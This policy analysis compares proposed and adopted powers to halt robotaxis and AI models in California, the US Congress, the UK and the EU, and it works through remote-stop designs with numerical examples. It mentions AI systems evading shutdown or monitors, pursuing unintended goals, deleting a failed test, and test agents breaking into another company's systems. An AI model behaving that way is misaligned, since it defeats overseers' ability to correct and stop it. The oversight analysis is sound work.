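In April 2026, California adopted a legal power for officials to order companies to halt their driverless cars. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have proposed similar powers over AI models, but their drafts differ on what must happen before an official can act, how soon a court can review the order, and whether anyone must protect the order from forgery.

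### Clearing robotaxis from an emergency

A company that receives a geofencing directive from California has two minutes to direct its fleet out of the closed area. If its cars stay in the area or enter it, the state may restrict or suspend the company's permit, according to the California DMV.

Since 1 July 2026, the rules have also required each company to keep a dedicated phone line open for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. Staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one city dispatcher waited 53 minutes. But the limit covers only the time to answer, so a company could answer every call immediately and still take an hour to move the car.

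Neither the DMV's announcement nor the California State Assembly's hearing paper explains how a company should check that a directive is genuine. A computer can easily verify a digital signature within two minutes, but an employee would barely have time to call the fire department back. A company could register each city's officials in advance and have its software check who signed the directive and whether the area lies within that city. It could then clear a small area immediately and call to confirm afterwards.

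A false directive covering two blocks would send some riders on a detour. One covering all of San Francisco would effectively stop the whole fleet wrongly, so a company should confirm it by phone before obeying, even if the call takes longer than two minutes. The penalties encourage companies to skip that call, because they could lose their permit for ignoring a genuine directive but would lose some fares by obeying a false one. The state could solve this by limiting the area that one official can close without confirmation.

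The phone line needs a similar check, because the company's remote staff must follow first responders' instructions and someone impersonating a police officer could call the same number. Before moving a car, the staff could compare the caller's account with what the car's cameras show.

The DMV also has its own power, which is slower but can last longer. Until 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV didn't want to go that far, so it got the company to agree to halve its fleet. Under the new rules, it can limit a fleet's size, area, speed or hours, or require a person in each car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing it has fixed the problem. The ban on Waymo's freeway driving in November was one such restriction.

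Checking compliance with ordinary traffic law is harder. A police officer who sees a driverless car break the law leaves a notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly's paper, police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it's unclear how they could confirm that the notice arrived. The rules also specify no penalty. A geofencing directive should be easier to enforce, because the city has its own record of when it sent the message.

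### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill in the House on 23 July 2026. It applies to an AI system if training it would cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require these companies to be able to stop a model's computation, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would write the detailed rules. The Secretary could also order any of these actions in an emergency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

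The bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating a series of graduated responses, though its sponsors say it would establish them. The options include slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An emergency order, however, must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a complete shutdown when suspending one account would be enough.

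#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can give an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
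- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad, since a coding agent that cheats on a task by deleting a failed test is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If the Secretary read the definition that way, the government could find grounds for an order against almost any large AI company in almost any week. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on its power.

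The bill is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says it lets the government act when a system poses a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". A credible risk is enough for the graduated responses that the Secretary may require companies to prepare, but not for an emergency order.

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses the problems behind two recent events. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In the other, by the sponsors' account, the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because they were so good at hacking. It is doubtful that the emergency power would have covered either event.

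The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that a test stops being structured once the agents are inside another company's computers. The bill also covers technology that companies make available to others, and the main model was a prototype that OpenAI did not offer to customers. As for the Anthropic models, having a dangerous ability is not an incident under the bill, although hiding one is. The Secretary could widen the definitions of the companies and systems covered, but not the list of incidents.

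#### After an order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical checks, and report to Congress. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and lets the company restore the service if the order was a mistake. It also leaves a complete copy of a possibly dangerous model that somebody could steal. The bill doesn't specify how the company must protect that copy.

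The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Within 60 days of the order, the company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic in September. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for an order. It gives no right of appeal to a hospital or bank that depends on the model.

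After a hearing, the government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violations in general and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, 25 days of the larger fine at its maximum would equal a year's revenue from the model. A company earning $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than obeying. The Attorney General could then ask a court to compel the company to obey.

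The deadlines for companies are long for an emergency law. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Hugging Face stopped a break-in by OpenAI's agents less than 15 days after it began. A company that finds a technical defect also has 30 days to correct it before it counts as a violation. If the defect were in the shutdown control, the company could go a month without a working stop and face no penalty.

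#### Securing the shutdown mechanism

The bill doesn't require companies to secure the shutdown mechanism against intruders, or to check that an order really comes from the Secretary. Within 180 days, CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, and these could cover security. The Secretary might also add security requirements when writing the rules, though the bill doesn't require it.

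This omission also affects the list of incidents. A company has to report the blocking of a genuine shutdown. But if an intruder forged an order and took a model away from millions of users, none of the four definitions of an incident would clearly apply, so the company might not have to tell the government. The bill therefore addresses failed stops much more than wrongful ones. Congress could correct this by adding forged or unauthorised shutdowns to the list and requiring companies to authenticate every order.

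In July the bill went to a House committee. Lieu has argued that Congress needs to pass it this year. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then has to start again.

### Britain's proposed last-resort power

The British proposal began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for companies that run essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it for the Commons debate on 16 June 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported it, including members of Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

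Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed regulations that let a senior minister shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. "Catastrophic" covers large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before the worst of the harm occurred, but not solely because of what an AI system was able to do.

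The amendment deals more fully than the American bill with whether an order would work. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, provide secure channels for the minister's instructions and hold regular drills. If an operator broke these rules, or seemed about to, the minister could send someone to turn the systems off. A remote attacker can't impersonate an official who is there in person, though staff would still have to check the official's identity.

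Shutting down a data centre is a crude measure, because a large one may also run payment systems or hold hospital records for customers with no connection to the AI. Unlike the American bill, the amendment has no option to slow a model down or switch to an earlier version. Before reopening, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

The minister would have to report each order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The High Court could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation, which the American bill doesn't offer. But the amendment mentions these remedies only when the minister uses the enforcement powers, such as closing the building. An operator that obeyed the first order would have to rely on the ordinary law for challenging ministers' decisions.

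In August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a broader version in the House of Lords. His amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale, whether or not they own a data centre. Anyone who broke the rules could go to prison for up to two years. Adding the penalty clause changed the numbering, so the provision giving a right to go to the High Court now refers to the wrong subsection. The error is easy to correct, but courts can't rely on that safeguard until it is.

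#### The government's answer

The UK government rejected the idea on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a BBC report.

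That is a good objection when the model runs abroad. An agent in an American data centre could attack a British hospital, and turning off computers in Britain wouldn't stop it. The objection is less convincing when the agent runs in Britain, because a British order could halt it. A British power would be useful mainly for accidents, since a deliberate attacker could rent computers in another country.

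In August the government proposed other powers in the same bill, which would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products or to disable equipment they had already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order and could forbid the company receiving it to discuss it. They would have to publish a notice naming that company, but not the supplier. Ordering every water company to stop using one AI model would come close to a partial shutdown of that model, with much less public scrutiny than Sobel proposed.

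On 19 October the government added an amendment on AI and cybersecurity. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to investigate AI-related incidents and prevent them from happening again, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine it and warns that Britain depends on foreign models. She cites research showing that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain. A shutdown power could give them another reason to do so, though one limited to catastrophes would probably worry them less than routine inspections.

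The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the bill again on 7 December. The bill very probably contains no last-resort shutdown power, since the government had rejected one in September. *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026) covers only duties to report incidents and warn customers. Those duties are much stricter than the American ones. Companies would have 24 hours to give a first notice of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a full report. A government must know about an incident to order a timely stop, so these deadlines may prove more useful than Lieu's 15 days, even without a power to order a shutdown.

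| | California's directive | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A public safety emergency | A listed incident that has already occurred | A security failure involving AI that could become catastrophic |
| Who gives the order | A local emergency official | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A senior minister |
| What it can require | Leaving or avoiding an area | Anything from suspending an account to a full shutdown | Shutting down a data centre or its AI systems |
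| Time to comply | Two minutes to direct the fleet | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Who else is told | Not covered in the DMV's announcement | Users where practicable, and Congress | Parliament, within seven days |
| Review | Not covered in the DMV's announcement | The Secretary or an appeals court, afterwards | The High Court, after enforcement |
| Compliance | Permit restrictions or suspension | Audits and daily fines | Drills and criminal penalties |

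### Anthropic's draft and the European stop button

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that overrides some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

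Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an obvious interest in a demanding test. But its draft would let the government act before any incident if it could convince a judge that a catastrophe was close. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary needs no judge but has to wait for an incident. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had not yet misbehaved might therefore fall under Anthropic's draft and not under Lieu's bill.

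Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who use a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, be able to stop it. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 14 doesn't require the button to work remotely or give any official the power to press it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they work, which should help protect the button too.

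These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In May, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Speed or prior review

Supporters of fast orders argue that an AI system can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their case. At the pace of the Hugging Face break-in, a six-hour wait for a hearing would have allowed more than 1,400 further actions. Opponents reply that judges can act within hours in an emergency, often after hearing only one side. Giving the Secretary more power also wouldn't have helped OpenAI's staff judge the early warnings correctly.

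Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Some customers will want that reassurance, but others may be put off by who they think might use the shutdown. The Pentagon, for example, worried that Anthropic might be able to disable its models during an operation.

The argument for prior review is that a wrongful order could do serious harm before anyone corrected it. A government might use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked, as Judge Lin found the US government had done when it first labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label stood for 23 days before she blocked it. If the government had been able to order a complete shutdown instead, 23 days offline might have driven many of Anthropic's customers to competitors for good.

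Supporters of fast orders can reply that a court could lift a wrongful order quickly, and that compensation could cover the losses. Lieu's bill offers no compensation and doesn't require the court to act quickly. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the speed of that review matters. Suppose one order in five is wrongful, a wrongful shutdown costs $10 million an hour, and each hour of delay to a justified shutdown costs $20 million. Suppose also that the judge always decides correctly.

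If a judge needs six hours to approve each order in advance, the average cost of delay per order is:

0.8 × 6 × $20 million = $96 million

If orders take effect at once and the judge lifts the wrongful ones after three days, the average cost is:

0.2 × 72 × $10 million = $144 million

Prior review is better in that case. But if the judge lifts wrongful orders within one day, acting first is better, because its cost falls to $48 million. If the Secretary takes the five days that Lieu's bill allows for answering a company's petition, the cost rises to $240 million, even if the Secretary then admits the mistake.

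The result also depends on how quickly the harm grows. A model that is helping an attacker spread through a power grid may do most of its damage in the first hour, so almost any delay is too long. Waiting six hours instead of one may add little harm if the model is giving dangerous advice to a few users. Congress could let the Secretary suspend an account or slow a model down immediately, but require a judge's approval before a full shutdown unless lives were at immediate risk.

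A full shutdown ordered without a judge could expire after 24 hours unless a court extended it. The government would have to produce its evidence within that time, and a company that had received a forged or mistaken order would not have to prove its innocence to get its service back. But the company would hold most of the evidence and could delay handing over its records so that the order expired. The judge would therefore need the power to extend the order for as long as the company withheld them.

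## Choosing an architecture

A law can require a company to stop its machines, but someone still has to decide who can send the command, how many people must approve it and what a machine does if it receives no signal. Cryptocurrency services have a lot of experience with these decisions, because thieves attack them often and many services can freeze an account or pause all trading. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts these emergency stops by who can trigger them and how much they halt. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) also considers how long a stop lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The same questions apply to cars and AI models.

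### Seven designs

| Design | Hijacking | Abuse | Accidental mass stop | Failed stop | Suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker alone holds the switch | One break-in can reach every machine | The maker, or its government, can stop customers | One mistake can reach every machine | The maker is slow, or has closed | Hosted AI models and robotaxis that the maker runs |
| Owner holds the switch | Reaches one owner's machines | The owner can strand drivers or users | Limited to one owner | The owner is asleep, or is the danger | Bus fleets, a company's own copy of a model |
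| Local stop only | The attacker has to be there | Anyone within reach can press it | Very unlikely | Nobody is nearby | Machines with a driver or attendant |
| Threshold authorisation | The attacker needs several holders | Several people have to agree | Another approver may notice the mistake | Too few holders answer | Rare commands that affect a whole fleet |
| Expiring permission | Blocking approvals stops machines | Whoever approves can refuse | An outage outlasts the grace period | The machine runs until its permission expires | AI chips, breath-test locks |
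| Graduated restriction | Mild levels do less harm | Mild levels are easier to misuse unnoticed | Smaller, if the mistake is at a mild level | Somebody chooses too mild a level | Hosted AI models, robotaxis |
| Gateway that delays commands | False commands have to pass inspection | The maker can't act alone, but the gateway's operator can block it | Somebody may catch the mistake in time | Genuine commands wait too | Buses that return to a depot |

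A designer can combine several of these architectures. A robotaxi company might keep control of the shutdown switch, require two approvals to halt the whole fleet, and equip its cars with a local stop control for firefighters.

Leaving the switch with the maker makes the most sense when the maker also runs the machines and has staff on duty at all hours. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House, would require this arrangement for large hosted models. The maker's control is harder to justify when the customer has bought the product. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Some American car lenders have a similar control and have sometimes used it by mistake.

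A switch controlled by the owner avoids that problem and suits a bus operator or a company that runs its own copy of a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor for AI chips that could enforce rules on how people use them. Either the chip's owner or a group as large as a quorum of states could set those rules. Who should control the switch depends on whom it is meant to restrain, since an owner who is misusing a model won't switch it off.

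The Dutch bus in Ruter's test comes close to having only a local stop, because its maker can't update it over the air and a driver is always aboard. A local stop works well for a bus like this but would be little use on an empty robotaxi in a freeway lane.

### Requiring several approvals

Under threshold authorisation, a command is valid only if at least k of n separate holders approve it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of capturing any one holder's key, and each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable when somebody needs a stop. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other calculations below.) If the holders are independent, the chance that the attacker captures enough keys is a binomial sum, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n and p is 0.01:

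chance of a wrongful stop = sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With two of three, the attacker needs exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

A justified stop fails if too few holders answer. With two of three, that means at least two are unreachable, so the sum has the same form:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

| Approvals needed | Wrongful stop, per year | Failed stop, per order |
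| --- | --- | --- |
| The only holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

If any one of three people can order a stop, a justified order almost never fails, but an attacker needs only one of the three keys. If all three must agree, about one justified order in seven fails. Requiring two of three is better than relying on a single holder, both for resisting attackers and for making sure justified orders go through. Requiring three of five is better still, with about a 0.001% chance that an attacker succeeds and a 0.1% chance that a justified order fails.

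All of this depends on the holders being independent. Suppose they keep their keys with the same cloud provider, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of breaking into it and taking every key. The chance of a wrongful stop with two of three becomes:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 = 0.0053, or about 0.5%

That is about 18 times as high as before. If the provider also has a 1% chance of being down when somebody needs a stop, the chance of a failed stop rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. Requiring three of five keys barely helps against the attacker, because the provider then holds all five.

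On 21 February 2025, attackers stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit required several employees to sign each transfer of this kind, but they all signed through the same outside platform. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers deceived one of the platform's developers and stole temporary keys to cloud services. They then altered the page that Bybit's employees saw so that the theft looked like a legitimate transfer (Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*). The employees approved it, so the attackers didn't need to steal their keys.

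People who approve a fleet-wide stop should see the order on separate systems, and at least one of them should call whoever asked for it. They also shouldn't all report to the same manager, who could tell them all to approve. If the worry is abuse by the company itself, at least one approver has to work outside it, perhaps for the city or a regulator.

Collecting approvals takes time, and Elem and Talmon found that the time needed to contain an attack varied with who had the authority to act. Liqwid, a cryptocurrency lending service, has a kill switch that key holders can trigger directly and a separate pause that needs four approvals. A robotaxi company could divide its commands similarly, letting one employee halt a few cars immediately but requiring approval from two of three to halt the fleet. Where a short halt is safe, it could also let one person stop the whole fleet for 15 minutes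 while the others decide whether to extend the halt.

### Permission that runs out

An ordinary remote stop works only if the machine receives a command. A machine with an expiring permission stops unless it keeps receiving approval, so the authority can stop it without knowing where it is. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes expiring permissions for AI chips because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

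In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which returns a signed licence for that number. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, and every operation uses up a little of it. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the operation it controls. An old licence won't work again, because the circuit generates a new number each time. To run the chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 security circuits would take up less than 1% of a large AI chip.

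A chip that receives no licence can't distinguish a refusal by the authority from a network failure, so it has to stop in both cases. The alarms that immobilised Porsches in Russia had the same weakness.

A grace period lets the machine run without fresh approval, which reduces wrongful stops but delays justified ones. For example, a machine might lose contact for more than a minute 50 times a year, but for more than an hour only five times a year, for more than a day once every two years, and for more than a week once every 20 years.

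| Grace period | Stops caused by lost contact | Longest wait for a justified stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 50 a year | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 5 a year | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 1 in 2 years | 1 day |
| 1 week | 1 in 20 years | 1 week |

Petrie suggests licences that last for days. These expire soon enough to make a smuggled chip useless, but far too slowly to halt an agent in the middle of a break-in. A chip also loses its remaining licensed time in a power cut, because its allowance starts at zero whenever it powers on. If the same power cut had brought down the network, the chips couldn't restart until somebody delivered new licences another way. Petrie mentions satellite links and carrying storage devices to the site.

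This design reverses the risks of threshold authorisation. A thief who captures enough keys can cause a failed stop by issuing licences that keep machines running, while key holders who don't answer cause wrongful stops. If all three holders had to approve each renewal, 14% of attempts would fail. With two of three, 0.7% would, and a grace period that allows several attempts further reduces the risk of a wrongful stop. Petrie recommends a quorum of this kind, with different keys for different batches of chips. Anyone who destroyed every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it, so the design also needs backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

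Breath-test locks for people convicted of drunk driving already use an expiring permission. In Connecticut, some drivers must have the lock recalibrated every 25 to 30 days to keep driving the car. On 14 March 2026 the manufacturer Intoxalock had what it called a "cyber event" and paused some of its systems as a precaution, according to CT Mirror (2026). Its service centres couldn't recalibrate the locks, and some drivers who were due couldn't start their cars, although nobody had sent a stop command. The company estimated that 7–10% of its 6,000 customers in the state, or 420 to 600 people, needed a recalibration during the outage. The number would have been much larger if every driver had been due on the same date, so it helps to stagger the dates when permissions expire.

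On 18 March, service centres began giving drivers 10 more days. Drivers in Michigan and Washington couldn't get this extension, according to Intoxalock (2026), and normal service resumed only on 22 March. The extension came four days late, and drivers had to get it from a service centre, which was hard to reach if their car wouldn't start. It would have been more useful if it had already been stored in the lock and drivers could activate it with a code.

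*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for chips that run at reduced capacity after their licence expires, rather than stopping completely. A hospital that lost its connection could then still analyse scans, but more slowly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version of chip licensing that a firmware update could add within a year to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. This would cover some chips already sold, provided their owners installed the update.

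The Wuhan outage suggests that expiring permission is a bad choice for a machine that might stop in traffic. A robotaxi could use a milder form, finishing its trip when the permission expires and then accepting no more passengers. In the UK, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* apply the opposite rule to home car chargers, which must still be able to charge a car if they lose their network connection.

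### Restricting in steps

The AI Kill Switch Act and California's robotaxi rules both include measures short of a full stop. Elem and Talmon's assessment of 705 attacks on cryptocurrency services offers some evidence that narrower measures work. Freezing particular accounts or pausing one feature did no worse at containing the damage than pausing a whole service or network, and was slightly faster at the median.

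This may be partly because people choose a narrow measure when they already know which account is to blame. If they don't know, a narrow measure may miss the problem, and they lose time before trying a wider one. The company needs a rule for when to move to a wider measure, such as when a second incident of the same kind follows the first restriction.

Milder levels are also easier to misuse quietly. Users notice within minutes if a model disappears, but they may put up with a 20% slowdown for weeks. The log and the notice to the people affected should therefore cover every level.

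### Holding commands at a gateway

A gateway like the one Ruter planned for its Yutong buses delays incoming commands so that somebody can inspect them. The delay suits a bus because the driver can still stop it by hand while a command is held.

In *ITS Norway mener* (2026), Breivik and Tjomsland warn against assuming that this is easy. Some Norwegian commentators had suggested removing the SIM card, but Breivik and Tjomsland point out that Ruter's tests never demonstrated this and only produced a proposal to isolate the communications module that contains the card. Further tests were due in autumn 2026. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals can also affect a modern vehicle, and a hidden chip can do the same job as a SIM card. Ruter found only one connection to its bus's critical functions, which is encouraging, but a gateway can only protect the connections that have been found.

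Breivik and Tjomsland also say that manufacturers encrypt their updates and don't let operators see their contents. Ruter's staff might then be able to delay an update but not read it. A delay would still let them install the update on one parked bus and check that the bus still drove, or wait a week to learn whether it had caused trouble elsewhere. Neither precaution would catch a harmful function that stayed inactive until later.

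British energy companies already send commands to smart meters through a gateway of this kind, and some of those commands can cut off a home's electricity. Under SECCo's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each company sets a limit on how many commands of each type it may send in a given period. The network operator, DCC, quarantines any that exceed the limit, and the company must send back a signed file marking each command for release or deletion. For critical commands the limit is zero unless the company has set a different one, so forgetting to set it holds up the company's own critical commands but doesn't help an intruder.

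The gateway can delay genuine commands for days. DCC has 24 hours to act on the signed file. It has up to 72 hours to apply a new limit, or 24 in urgent cases. An earlier version of the system notified companies of a quarantine by email, and SECCo's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) notes that the message might go unseen. A household can usually wait a day for a change to its meter, but a robotaxi heading for a flooded road needs a stop command within seconds. A gateway for robotaxis could pass a stop command for a single car immediately and hold only updates and commands that affect many cars.

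### Fleet groups and rate limits

A rate limit spreads a wrongful order out in time, so that somebody can cancel it before it reaches every machine. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and its system halts at most 20 a minute. If staff need 10 minutes to notice a wrongful order and cancel it, 200 cars will have stopped. A justified order to halt the whole fleet will take 50 minutes. If the company doubles the limit to 40 a minute, the justified order takes only 25 minutes, but the wrongful one stops 400 cars. As long as staff cancel the order before it reaches the whole fleet:

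cars wrongly stopped × time for a full stop = fleet size × time to notice

Here the right-hand side is 10,000 car-minutes, whatever the limit. Changing the limit makes one kind of error less serious and the other more serious. To reduce both, the company has to notice wrongful orders sooner.

British home chargers spread commands out without anyone having to count them. Under the same regulations, each charger normally waits a random time of up to 10 minutes before it starts charging or changes speed, so an instruction to thousands of chargers takes effect gradually. The owner can cancel the delay, and its maximum must be adjustable over the network, which helps in managing the grid. For a remote stop, it would be better to fix the maximum inside the machine, where an intruder couldn't change it remotely.

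Dividing a fleet into groups with separate keys and servers limits the damage even if nobody notices the wrongful order. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated hackers disabling many cars at once in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces. Disabling one large manufacturer's cars, about 10% of the total, would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the street network in rush hour. If the city's connected cars used 20 separate communication networks, with 5% of the cars on each, a break-in to one would have a less than 10% chance of breaking up the street network.

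But somebody who needs to halt every car then has to reach all 20 groups. If each group has a 2% chance of missing its order, there is a 33% chance that at least one group keeps driving. The groups also must not share anything that could stop them all. If they all take updates from one server, for example, a bad update can still stop every car.

### Weighing a stop against its misuse

Stopping 1,000 cars at once can be far more disruptive than stopping them one at a time, partly because the cars wait longer for help. Suppose a company has 20 recovery crews, and each crew takes 20 minutes to clear a car. If the 1,000 cars stop at different times over a year, each waits 20 minutes, for a total of about 330 hours. If they all stop at once, the crews need 50 rounds to clear them. The last cars wait nearly 17 hours and the average wait is 8.5 hours, for a total of 8,500 hours, about 25 times as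 long.

Stopped cars can also block a road together when none of them could do it alone. On a two-lane road, a driver can pass one stopped car by changing lanes, but two side by side leave no way through. Vivek and colleagues derived the chance that this happens somewhere on a road of length L, if m cars stop at random places in each lane:

chance of a block = 1 − [1 − (s/L) × (2 − s/L)]^(m²)

Here s is 14 metres. If two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are closer together than that, other cars can't steer between them. The exponent is m² because each stopped car in one lane can form a block with any stopped car in the other. On a one-kilometre road, the chance of a complete block is about 3% with one stopped car in each lane, 22% with three and 64% with six. Six times as many stopped cars make a complete block about 23 times as likely.

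In this model the cars stop wherever they are, so cars that pulled over would block far fewer roads. Disabling a fleet of 1,000 also wouldn't split Manhattan into disconnected areas. With up to about 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95% of the street network stayed open, though in one run 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood just south of Central Park. If a wrongful order could reach only one group of cars, scattering that group across the city would be better than keeping it in one district.

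A remote stop is worth having if the harm it averts is greater than the expected loss from wrongful stops:

harm averted = justified stops × chance that each works × harm averted by each

expected loss = chance of a wrongful stop × its cost

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis needs a complete halt twice a year, and each successful halt averts $500,000 of harm. Suppose also that a wrongful halt of the whole fleet costs $20 million, including the delays to traffic and ambulances. The approval rules above then give these amounts per year:

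| Approvals needed | Harm averted | Expected loss | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only holder | $950,000 | $200,000 | $750,000 |
| Any one of three | $1,000,000 | $594,000 | $406,000 |
| Two of three | $993,000 | $6,000 | $987,000 |
| Two of three, shared cloud provider | $983,000 | $106,000 | $877,000 |
| All three | $857,000 | $20 | $857,000 |

Letting any one of three people halt the fleet is the worst choice here, even though this shutdown method almost never fails. Sharing a cloud provider reduces the benefit by $110,000 a year, so the company would gain by spending anything less than that each year on separate providers.

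The result depends on what the cars do when they stop. If they parked at the kerb, and a wrongful halt cost $500,000 instead of $20 million, the company with one holder would gain $195,000 a year, nearly as much as the $237,000 it would gain by moving to two of three.

With one holder, the stop would do more harm than good if a wrongful halt cost more than $95 million. A company may not know whether a wrongful halt could cost that much, especially if it has seen only small ones. In the cryptocurrency attacks that Elem and Talmon examined, rare catastrophes accounted for much of the risk, so a few quiet years would have been a poor guide to the eventual losses. If the cost of a mass stop is this uncertain, capping the number of cars that one order can stop is safer than relying on an estimate of the average cost.

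### Acceptance tests

Before accepting a remote stop, a buyer should see it work on the machines and network that will use it. The supplier's test results are less convincing, because the supplier chose the conditions.

The time to stop should run from the first request for a halt until the last machine is in a safe state. This includes the time spent finding the people who must approve the order, so at least one test should take place without warning, at three in the morning on a public holiday. The buyer should look at the slowest machines as well as the average. For example, a robotaxi contract might require 95% of the fleet to be parked within 10 minutes and the rest within 30.

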